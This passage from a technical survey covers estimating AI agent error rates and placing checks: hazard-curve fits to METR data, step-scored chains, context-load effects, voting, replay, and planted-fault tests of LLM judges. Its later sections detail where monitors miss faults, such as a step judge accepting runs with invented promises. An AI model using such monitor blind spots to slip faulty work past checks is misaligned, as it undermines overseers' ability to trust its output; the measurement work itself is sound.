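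### How well a constant hazard fits

If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or about 3 times shorter. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord considered the difference tolerable for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, because the measurements were noisy. But the deviation is in the same direction across models, with agents failing more often at short tasks than a constant hazard predicts.

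Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change to Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve adds one parameter, the shape a, to the constant-hazard formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^a).

The hazard is constant when the shape parameter a is 1, falls as the task goes on when a is below 1, and rises when a is above 1. Hamilton estimated a to be below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. With a between 0.6 and 0.9, the 50% horizon is 3.5 to 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon, which agrees with METR's measurements.

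The log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord found the Weibull more plausible in advance. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a two-hour horizon, using typical values of b and a from the published fits.

| Curve | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 1 hour | Success at 8 hours | Length for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 92% | 71% | 6% | 1.7 minutes |
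| Log-logistic, b = 0.8 | 84% | 64% | 25% | 23 seconds |
| Weibull, a = 0.6 | 82% | 63% | 20% | 6 seconds |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves are almost the same between 15 minutes and one hour but differ at very high reliability. Ord reports a case in which the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is one twentieth of that from the log-logistic curve. The data do not show which curve is right, so neither is a sound basis for deriving the error rate of a highly reliable agent.

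For ordinary task lengths, the estimated error rate depends mainly on which point of the curve it comes from. On the log-logistic curve in the table, the average hazard, −ln S(t)/t, is 0.012 per minute for 15-minute tasks and 0.0029 for eight-hour tasks. Converting the 50% horizon gives a constant 0.0058, about half the first rate and twice the second. It is therefore better to use the success rate at the length of task the agent will do than to convert the 50% horizon.

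A declining hazard would also affect where to put checks. With a shape of 0.6, 44% of a task's total hazard falls in its first quarter, so checks should be closest together at the start. METR's curve compares different tasks, so it can't show whether the hazard declines within a task. It could plausibly decline because an agent that gets through the early steps has understood the task and seldom fails afterwards.

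Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* derives a curve of the right form without using a hazard rate. A long task contains more subtasks than a short one, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one, and Hilton supposes that the hardest subtask decides the outcome. In his model, the task draws n random numbers and the agent draws m. The agent succeeds if it has the largest number, which happens with probability m/(m + n). If n is proportional to the length of the task, this is METR's log-logistic curve with b = 1. When Hilton ran METR's code, the fitted slopes for 14 models lay between 0.71 and 1.13, mostly a little below 1. Noise in the human times would flatten the curve, which could account for the slopes below 1.

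Hilton thinks both accounts are incomplete, because his own leaves out failures on easier subtasks and a constant hazard leaves out recovery from small errors. Ord replied that it would be more natural to model a series of subtasks of varying difficulty, all of which the agent must pass, than to compare maxima. He described the constant hazard as a first approximation that he expected others to improve on. If Hilton's account is closer to the truth, an average error rate per step is a poor guide, because the risk would be concentrated in one hard subtask. Evenly spaced checks would then mostly examine sound work, and repeated attempts at the hard subtask might keep failing.

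*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also gives direct evidence that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. It refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the models was nearly flat. If an agent succeeds about equally often at both ends of that range, its average hazard per human-minute is about 15 times higher on 2-minute tasks than on 30-minute tasks. A per-minute rate measured on tasks in that range is therefore of very little use for predicting success on the next task.

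### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

METR's page reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR currently makes six runs per task. If every run had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have six identical outcomes. The 50% in "50% horizon" is therefore largely the share of tasks that the agent can do at all.

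For someone placing checks, this means redoing a segment will often be unnecessary on the first third of tasks and useless on the second. It also means the hazard may not decline on any individual task. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.002 per minute and the other half 0.02, so the average hazard at the start is 0.011. After two hours, 79% of runs on the easy tasks are still going, but only 9% of runs on the hard ones. The average hazard among the remaining runs is then 0.0039, a fall of almost two thirds, although no task's hazard has changed. Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote in 2025.

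An error rate estimated from unchecked runs can understate how often checks will find errors. In the example, 44% of unchecked runs survive two hours, which gives an average hazard of 0.0069 per minute by the formula above. But if perfect checks return every faulty run to its last sound state, the hard tasks remain in the sample until they are finished, so the average hazard stays at 0.011 per minute of progress.

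Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved the point about mixtures in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. For every log-logistic curve with b no greater than 1, and every Weibull curve with a shape no greater than 1, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly that curve. More data of the same kind cannot show whether the curve comes from such a mixture or from tasks that each follow the curve, because both explanations predict the same success rate at every length.

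Zhao then allowed the hazard to change within tasks as well. In this frailty model, task i has the success probability

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^a),

where s is a constant that sets the scale. Z is the frailty of the task, an unobserved difficulty that multiplies its hazard and is the same for all runs of it. The shape a now describes the hazard inside a task, and the distribution of Z has to be the same for short and long tasks. Zhao proved that a log-logistic curve with slope b can come from any within-task shape of b or more, and a Weibull curve from any shape at least as large as its own. A curve with b = 0.8 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises steeply. Hamilton's 0.6 is a lower limit on the within-task shape, and in a simulation with a constant hazard in every task Zhao obtained a Weibull fit of 0.53.

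### What repeated runs add

METR ran each agent on each task several times, and the agreement between those runs contains the missing information. Consider two independent runs of the same task. The chance that both succeed is p² = e^(−2Z(t/s)^a). Since 2(t/s)^a equals (2^(1/a)·t/s)^a, this is also the chance that a single run succeeds at an equally frail task 2^(1/a) times as long. That is true for every value of Z, and so it is true of the average over all tasks:

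chance that two runs both succeed at length t = S(2^(1/a)·t).

On an axis of log2 t, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/a. If the hazard is constant, the shift is 1, because completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a two-hour task once. The shift is less than 1 if the hazard rises and more than 1 if it falls.

Close agreement between runs points to a rising hazard because it means the tasks are very unequal, and mixing very unequal tasks flattens the curve a great deal. For the observed curve to fall as fast as it does despite this flattening, the hazard within each task has to be rising.

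The differences to measure are small. For an agent with b = 0.8, two runs at the horizon length both succeed 33% of the time if the within-task shape is 0.8, 36% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2. METR's description of GPT-5 allows a rough comparison. If the model always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on average on the rest, then both runs succeed in 40% to 44% of pairs, depending on how the successes are spread across the remaining tasks. That suggests a shape above 1. Agreement is also high across the whole data set. As Zhao notes, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were unanimous, whereas independence would predict about 60%.

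### The reanalysis of METR's data

Zhao applied the two-run method to both of METR's public data releases. The first has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs. The second, which METR (2026) published in January with new software for running the agents, has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. The two share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication. Zhao kept models that had attempted at least 60 tasks more than once, which left 33 models in the first release and 20 in the second. Zhao then calculated a 95% interval for 1/a under many choices of tasks, runs and weights.

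None of these intervals lay entirely above 1. There were 374 for the first release and 252 for the second, plus 43 that used only pairs of runs from different batches or different days. The intervals reuse the same runs many times, so their number overstates the evidence. Zhao calls the result a failure to detect a declining hazard, which is weaker than evidence against one.

The results are stronger for the more capable models. Zhao separately analysed those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, and the table shows how many of them had an interval entirely below 1, which means a rising hazard in this statistical model.

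| Data used | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of four hours or less | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks timed on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

With all tasks and pairs included, the estimates of 1/a for these models ranged from 0.24 to 0.74, which corresponds to a shape a between about 1.3 and 4. At a shape of 2, three quarters of a task's hazard falls in its second half.

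The last row of the table gives the most reason to doubt that the hazard rises within tasks. A real rise should show most clearly on the tasks with the best-measured lengths, but in the second release it is no longer detectable on those tasks for any model. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also change. Over all models in that release, the median of 1/a is 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for tasks timed on people, and 0.98 for tasks whose times METR estimated. The median for all tasks is lower than for either group, which suggests that combining two unlike groups produces some of the apparent rise. Zhao gives this and errors in the human times as possible explanations, but could not establish either.

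The method also needs runs of the same task to be independent once its difficulty is fixed. Runs launched together may share a broken server or a faulty tool, and then they succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, which makes the hazard appear to rise. Zhao found no sign of extra agreement within batches, but the test had at most a 13% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, which is why the second row matters. The comparison between batches holds up well in the first release, but in the second only five of the ten models had enough pairs of runs from different batches. Random error in the human times would instead hide a rise.

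Other analyses of the same data reach similar results. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the horizon at which four runs of a task all succeed and found it about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. A constant hazard would make it 4 times shorter. Under the frailty model, the measured ratio corresponds to a shape of about 1.6. An anonymous conference submission that used a more flexible distribution of frailty also found shapes above 1. All of these analyses use METR's runs, so any fault in those runs would affect them all.

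Even a perfect estimate of a describes how the hazard changes within a task only under the prefix assumption, that the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps standing alone as a short task. If tasks four times as long instead have twice the hazard at every step, the total hazard grows as the 1.5th power of length, and the two-run method gives a shape of 1.5 even though the hazard is constant within each task. Zhao proved that when end-of-task outcomes are compatible with the prefix assumption, no method that uses only those outcomes can detect that the assumption is false. It was false in his own experiments with step-by-step scoring.

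Checks should come closer together towards the end of a run if the hazard rises as the agent works, but from the beginning if long tasks are harder throughout. METR's outcomes fit both explanations, so they aren't a good reason to space checks unevenly. An analyst can get the average fatal-error rate at a given task length directly from the success rate at that length, whichever explanation is correct.

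## Error rates from tasks in which every step can be scored

Scoring every step can show whether an agent becomes less reliable as it works or whether long tasks are harder from their first step, which outcomes at the end of a run cannot show. On ordinary tasks this scoring takes a careful reader, so experimenters build artificial chains, such as a ledger or a running sum, for which a short program computes the correct state after each step. The program finds the first error in every run, and the experimenter calculates ε from these first errors as with human labels. The experimenter can also change the length of the task, the text in the context or the wording of the instructions while keeping everything else the same.

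A program can score a step in two ways. It can compare the agent's state with the correct state, in which case every step after an uncorrected error counts as wrong. Or it can check whether the agent changed its state by the right amount, whatever state it started from. The second method yields more data because steps after a run's first error are still usable. But the agent can see its earlier errors when it takes those steps and may fail more often, so the measured rate can be higher than ε.

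### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao did not test the prefix assumption in the reanalysis of METR's runs, but did test it in four preregistered experiments, whose main analyses were fixed before the data came in. Each task gives the model a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model multiplies the current value by the next number in the first list and adds the next number in the second. A 24-step task is exactly the first half of a 48-step task, so under the prefix assumption the model should get the first 24 steps right equally often in both.

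Models were less likely to get the same early steps right when the task was longer. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on attempted 100 tasks eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps and in 573 of 800 when it had 48, a difference of 15.5 percentage points (95% interval 10.7 to 20.1). Two further experiments on fresh tasks gave differences between 9.5 and 14 points. In the fourth experiment, gpt-oss-20b's success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

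The pilot figures correspond to an average error rate of 0.57% over the first 24 steps in the short task and 1.4% in the long one. If a perfect check costs as much as a step, the best interval between checks is about 13 steps at the lower rate and 8 at the higher.

With the sampling settings its developers recommend, Qwen3-8B did about equally well on the 24-step and 48-step versions of the task up to step 18, and the extra errors came after that. Of the runs still correct after step 18, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% failed in those same steps when it continued to step 48. The error rate at a given step therefore depends on how many steps remain.

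A longer task has longer lists and also requires more values. To separate the two effects, Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first half of the values. This meant adding a sentence to the prompt, so Zhao also tested that sentence with the short lists. The table shows by how many percentage points each change lowered accuracy on the first half.

| Change | Qwen3-8B, 24 to 48 steps | gpt-oss-20b, 48 to 96 steps |
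|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Doubling the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for all the values and dropping the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists accounted for the largest part of the loss for both models, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt for Qwen3-8B. They also made Qwen3-8B write 42% more, so the cause could be looking up entries in a longer list or reasoning for longer. For gpt-oss-20b, some of the third effect may come from 69 long runs that gave no readable answer. Even if all 69 had the first half right, the total loss would be at least 22.8 points.

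Adding steps to a task can lower accuracy even when the steps do not depend on each other. When Zhao gave the model the starting value of every step, so that each sum was independent, doubling the number of sums still lowered accuracy on the first 24 by 3.6 percentage points from 99.9%. An agent that handles a batch of unrelated records in one call may have the same problem.

Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Of the runs still correct at the start of each six-step block, 1.4% to 4.6% failed within it, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. The restart shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, and the experiment can't show which change lowered the error rate.

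A check that passes supplies such a verified midpoint. If a fresh copy of the agent then continues from the saved state with only the material it still needs, the check may lower the error rate of the following steps as well as catch past errors. An agent that continues in the same long context would not get this benefit. The interval formula leaves the benefit out because it treats ε as fixed.

The prefix assumption is therefore false for this task, and an ε measured on short tasks is too low for long ones. The hazard also rose within the long runs. In the pilot, the model completed all 48 steps about 50 percentage points less often than it would have if each task's hazard had been the same in both halves of the run. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it doesn't rely on the prefix assumption, as the METR analysis does.

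Both models are small, and neither was acting as an agent with tools. The rates also vary between samples of tasks. In two experiments with the same settings and 100 tasks each, the share of runs failing in steps 19 to 24 of a 24-step task was 1.8% in one and 5.4% in the other. Even with perfect scoring, an estimate from 100 tasks can be off by a factor of two or three.

### Error rate against context load

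Zhao's tasks give the whole input at the start, but an agent's context usually grows as it works. Anchan and Sen's ledger task shows how that growth can affect ε. Each transaction added about 400 tokens to the agent's conversation, and a program scored every step by whether the balance changed by the right amount. The table gives the failure rates for a single agent that kept its whole history, with and without the fee steps, which inherit earlier errors.

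| Tokens in context | Failed steps, all kinds | Failed steps, without fees |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 11.2% | 6.6% |
| 13,000–16,000 | 18.5% | 12.9% |
| 20,000–25,000 | 29.4% | 22.7% |
| 30,000–36,000 | 59.8% | 54.8% |
| 36,000–45,000 | 70.7% | 68.2% |

Length alone probably doesn't explain this rise. When Anchan and Sen put 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before a word problem, the same model's arithmetic hardly got worse. In the ledger, the agent has to find old amounts in its history, which contains its own mistakes. It also had only 512 tokens per step for reasoning and answer, and 5.1% of its calls hit that limit. Excluding those calls lowers the last figure in the table from 68.2% to 59.9%.

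One remedy is to hand the work to a fresh copy of the agent every few transactions, with a short note giving the balance, the open holds and the recent transactions. The note may leave something out, so Anchan and Sen measured the effect on accuracy. They ran twelve transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note averaging 183 tokens. With the note, 2.0% of steps failed, compared with 5.2% in the continued conversation. This improvement was slightly smaller than the shorter context alone should have produced, and Anchan and Sen attribute the difference to the handoff. The difference lowers the chance of getting all five transactions right by about 3.5%, but the interval runs from roughly a 10% gain to a 16% loss.

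They then predicted how many ledgers would be entirely correct, excluding fees. For each ledger, they multiplied the success probabilities of its steps, taking each probability from the curve at that step's context load, and included the handoff loss.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Handoff every five, predicted | Handoff every five, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
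| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Every prediction is within 9 percentage points of the result. The single-agent columns are the weaker test because the curve came from those runs, whereas the predictions for the handoff system used none of its results. For the handoff system, the predicted average error rates per scored step were 2.7%, 2.9% and 3.0%, and the observed rates were 2.1%, 3.2% and 2.5%. Anchan and Sen settled some details of the analysis only after the runs were complete, so a test on a second task would be useful.

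A single ε would have predicted the results much less accurately. At the 2.1% rate measured in a nearly empty context, one agent should get 38% of 50-transaction ledgers right, but it got 6%. Measuring the whole curve took 40,600 model calls, including the handoff runs, and cost about ten dollars, so anyone whose agent's steps a program can score could afford to do the same.

### Errors left in the history

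Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) reported the first widely discussed experiment of this kind in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

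To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This happened even to models with over 200 billion parameters that were nearly perfect when the history was correct. They called the effect self-conditioning, and it disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could perform in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy, and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

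Those are 2025 models, and later findings differ. Both of Zhao's models reasoned and still did worse on the same steps in a longer task, so reasoning does not remove every effect of length. Errors also still cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. That difference alone doesn't prove that errors cause further errors, because hard stretches of a task would produce it too. Wang and colleagues cite a similar pattern in an early GPT-4 coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The error rate after correct steps is the better estimate of ε.

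A step can also contain several operations with different error rates. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time without reasoning. For each record, the model counted how many it had processed, added two numbers, and said whether the record's code had appeared before. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. The rate of first errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

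The model missed codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier about as often late in the run as before. The new errors involved codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the run, and new codes that the model wrongly called repeats. The later steps were harder, but the model did not get worse at the same kind of recall. A different arrangement of the records would have given a different curve.

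Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the counter failed in all 20 runs. It also failed in all 20 runs with a list of the codes already seen, which was meant to help. Text that makes one operation easier can therefore raise the overall ε. In another test, Serval set one of the model's own counter values 10 too high. The model carried the error forward in every run, but it returned to the right count within two steps when each later message included the correct value. This supports putting the verified state in the agent's context after a check, although Serval repeated the reminder at every step and did not show that giving it once is enough.

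### One step per call

If a growing context raises the error rate, an agent might avoid the problem by receiving only the current state at each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme version of this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call received the strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new arrangement.

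Meyerson and colleagues could estimate ε without running the chain because the correct arrangement before every move is known. They drew a random sample of steps, gave the model the correct starting point for each, and counted wrong answers. This method matches the definition of ε exactly, and the calls can run in parallel. The rate stayed roughly constant as they added disks, which fits Zhao's finding that a fresh start restores the short-task rate.

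They then called the model repeatedly on each step until one answer led by v votes. If errors are independent and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the wrong answer wins with probability of about (ε/(1 − ε))^v. For a 95% chance of getting every move right, a lead of three votes is enough if ε is below about 0.36%. With that lead, the small model GPT-4.1-mini completed the puzzle without an error.

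The independence assumption nearly held. In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step was wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. A sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any particular step, so it can estimate the average error rate well and still miss the step that stops the run.

This matters much more on other puzzles. *LEAD* (2026) applied the same voting to Checkers Jumping, where errors concentrate on a few hard steps. Voting did not fix the errors on those steps, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Anyone who estimates ε from sampled steps should therefore run each step several times to check whether retries are independent, as the interval formula assumes.

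### Replaying real runs

Real tasks rarely have a known correct state after each step, but many have a test at the end. An experimenter can use that test to measure a step's effect without judging whether the step looks wrong. They save the agent's environment at several points in a recorded run, restart the agent many times from each point, and count how often it succeeds. If 60% of restarts succeed from the point after step 10 but only 20% from the point after step 11, the agent's action at step 11 lowered its chance of success by 40 percentage points.

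Shen, Tang and colleagues (*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, October 2026) studied 47 failed runs of a coding agent based on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. They rebuilt each run by re-executing its recorded commands, and saved the state every five steps up to step 50 and every ten after that. They restarted the agent eight times from each saved point. Where the success rate fell by at least 0.25 between neighbouring points, they tested points in between to narrow down the location of the drop. They then raised the number of restarts on both sides of the largest drop to 32.

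Eight restarts are enough only for a rough first estimate. Repeating them at 30 points changed the estimated success rate by a median of 0.00 and a maximum of 0.38. When the true success rate is near 0.5, the difference between two eight-restart estimates has a standard error of 0.25, which is as large as the drop they are meant to detect. With 32 restarts, the standard error of a single estimate is about 0.08.

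Even that didn't reliably locate a single step. When Shen and colleagues simulated the whole procedure on their measured curves, it found the step with the largest drop in 28% of repetitions and came within three steps in 47%. Skipping the 32-restart stage roughly halved the cost and reduced the exact matches to 16%. One reason is that in 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success fell over several steps, so no single error was decisive.

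The location of the largest drop in the chance of success is still useful as a rough average. The drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run, usually while the agent was reading files, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. A check that examines only edits would therefore often come too late. At 66% of the steps that four OpenAI models had labelled as the first mistake, the measured chance of success did not fall. Those measurements used as few as 16 restarts on each side of the step, so they could easily miss a drop of 0.1, but they are a further reason to doubt exact labels from models. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of 10 tested labels.

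Replay can also show whether starting again is worthwhile. In 30 of the runs, Shen and colleagues identified a point at which a fresh start looked better than continuing. They then made 240 fresh starts with the steps that remained, and 39% of these starts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

The method takes many restarts, 331 per failed run on average, and it needs an environment that can be restored exactly, which is impossible once an agent has emailed a customer. About a quarter of the recorded runs did not reproduce the same output the second time. The curves also do not give an ε, because they come only from failed runs on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. Estimating ε would also require a rule for how large a drop counts as an error.

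### From chains to open-ended work

Each step in an artificial chain has one correct next state, so a program can recognise an error immediately. Open-ended work often allows several good plans, and a sensible action may turn out badly. Sinha and colleagues note that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real tasks. An agent with tools would also write a few lines of code to add the numbers, so the rates in this section provide little evidence of how often such an agent gets a sum wrong.

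Chains also give the agent few opportunities to discover its mistakes. A coding agent can run tests and see them fail, but a model keeping a running total gets no such signal. Studies disagree about how often agents use these opportunities. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which covers agents in three areas where companies already use them, concludes that they do not make more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones, but fail because they rarely notice or reverse the first mistake. Qi and colleagues, however, found that agents repaired 62% of their non-decisive errors. The two studies may have counted different things, since Qi and colleagues included every local slip. If the first study is right, a constant ε could suit such agents better than the ledger suggests.

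Current models still do worse as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests them on writing code for 3D scenes that run through a series of stages. In one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as it did on short sequences. A constant loss of 12% to 15% per added stage would produce the same fall, so the result does not show that ε rises. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI. An error rate therefore applies to a model together with the software that runs it, and a change to either is a reason to measure again.

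## Detection probabilities from planted faults

Deciding where to place checks also requires the detection probability, d, and the false-alarm rate, f. To measure them, the analyst must already know where the faults are in a set of runs. Finding natural faults by reading recordings is slow and often uncertain, so the analyst can instead insert one fault into a correct run and test whether the check flags it.

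Software engineers have evaluated their tests this way since the 1970s. In mutation testing, a tool makes one small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the program's tests. If every test still passes, the tests have missed a fault. The share of altered programs that fail at least one test shows how well the tests detect faults. With agents, the analyst alters a recorded run instead of a program, and evaluates a check instead of a set of tests.

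To plant a fault, the analyst replays the run in a fresh copy of its environment, makes the faulty call there, and records what the tools return. Editing the recording is not enough, because the later steps depend on the altered one. If the analyst changed the order number in a tool call but left the old result in place, a judge could detect the mismatch without detecting the fault.

### A support desk with six planted faults

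*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applied this method to a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A fixed script produces the correct runs by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy, checking eligibility, issuing the refund or passing the case to a person, and replying. The refund tool pays out even without an eligibility check, so a run can break the procedure and still end with the right refund.

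The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. Mohammadi compared five checks. The first is a program with eight rules. The second uses the language model Qwen2.5 14B, which received only the customer's request and the final reply. The third, a step judge, uses the same model but gives it the whole run and instructs it to check each step. The fourth takes the majority verdict of three samples from the step judge, and the fifth is the step judge with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as its model. The table gives the share of runs that each check flagged.

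| Planted fault | Rules | 14B, reply only | 14B, each step | Majority of three | 8B, each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 0% | 34% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 100% | 34% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 100% | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
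| Stops early with a holding message | 100% | 100% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 50% | 18% | 16% | 100% |
| None (clean runs) | 0% | 33% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

The first four faults do not change the reply, so the reply-only judge received the same text with and without the fault and could not detect it. Its recall on these faults was still between 34% and 76%, because it was reacting to something in the clean replies. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Recall was highest for the two faults that can only occur where a refund is due, because the judge often flagged those cases even without a fault.

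### Why recall needs a clean control

This problem shows up in paired discrimination, which is a judge's flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean runs they were made from. The reply-only judge flagged 17 of the 50 runs with a repeated order lookup and the clean versions of the same 17, so its recall is 34% but its paired discrimination is zero.

Suppose that 5% of an agent's runs refund the wrong amount, and the reply-only judge decides which runs to accept. The judge would flag 76% of the faulty runs and also 76% of the clean ones, so the share of faulty runs among those it accepts would be 0.05 × 0.24 / (0.05 × 0.24 + 0.95 × 0.24), which is still 5%. The agent would also need about four attempts for each accepted run. An analyst who knew only the recall of 76%, and assumed no false alarms, would calculate that 0.05 × 0.24 / (0.05 × 0.24 + 0.95) = 1.2% of accepted runs are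 faulty.

The false-alarm rate to subtract has to come from clean versions of the same cases, not from the average over all clean runs. The judge flagged 74% of refunds without an eligibility check and 33% of all clean runs, a difference of 41 percentage points, although it detected none of the missing checks. The average was lower because it included many clean runs in which no refund was due, and the judge rarely flagged those.

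The 8B judge is a more extreme example. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99% and its paired discrimination was about zero. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.85, but because three quarters of the runs were faulty, flagging every run would score about the same. It identified the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so its choice of step carried some information about the faults even though its verdicts were useless.

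Paired discrimination shows whether a judge detects anything, but the formulas for placing checks use d and f separately. A difference d − f of 0.4 could mean d = 0.4 and f = 0, or d = 0.9 and f = 0.5. Acceptance multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The second check leaves fewer faults but rejects half of the correct work.

### What the step judge caught and missed

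The 14B model flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, and none of the 100 clean runs, when it was given every step and told to check each one. With only 100 clean runs, the 95% interval for f extends to 3.6%. That uncertainty matters little if the agent retries after a flag, because false flags would add at most about 4% to the number of attempts. It matters much more if a person has to examine every flag and real faults are rare.

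These detection probabilities are per run of about six steps, not per step. But when the fault was a step the agent had taken, the judge identified the exact step in all 209 runs it flagged. The agent could then return to the step before the fault instead of starting over.

Both the input and the instruction contributed to this result. In a later experiment, Mohammadi gave the judge every step but asked it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. Paired discrimination on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The judge still flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or had the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. An estimate of d therefore applies to a particular combination of model, input and instruction. A newer version of the software that ran the model also changed the reply-only judge's recall by up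 to 54 points, though its discrimination on those four faults stayed at zero.

The step judge missed most invented promises, flagging 9 of 50 (18%). One faulty reply told the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which no tool result mentioned. The judge found that all six steps followed the procedure and accepted the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Mohammadi made all 50 faults from only four invented sentences. The judge flagged the one about an apology voucher in 8 of 8 runs, and the other three in 1 of 42 runs combined. If each sentence had appeared equally often, recall would have been 27%. The measured recall therefore reflects those four sentences more than invented promises in general.

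Asking the same model three times and taking a majority vote tripled the cost but hardly helped. For 32 of the 50 invented promises, none of the three samples flagged the run, so the vote could not catch them. The acceptance formula assumes independent checks, but repeated samples of one judge are not independent.

Combining two different kinds of check can detect more faults than either alone. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that a rule-based checker detected 71% of faults planted in medical agents' runs and a majority vote of language-model judges detected 87%. Together they detected 97%, so they missed largely different faults. If their misses were independent, the combined figure would be 1 − 0.29 × 0.13 = 96%. The test set's own grader detected 91% but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check.

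### Measuring the harm an error does

Planted faults can also show how much an error at a given point damages the final result. The experimenter runs a workflow normally, replaces one stage's output with a faulty version, reruns the later stages and records how far the final accuracy falls.

*Sherlock* applies this to more than 100 workflows and over 15,000 traces. The workflows are graphs whose stages each make a model call, sometimes with tools. The researchers plant three classes of fault in proportion to their frequency in an earlier study of failures in multi-agent systems. About 53% are wrong outputs, 29% are altered instructions and 19% are losses of earlier context. They set the sampling temperature to zero so that random variation between runs would not look like an effect of the fault.

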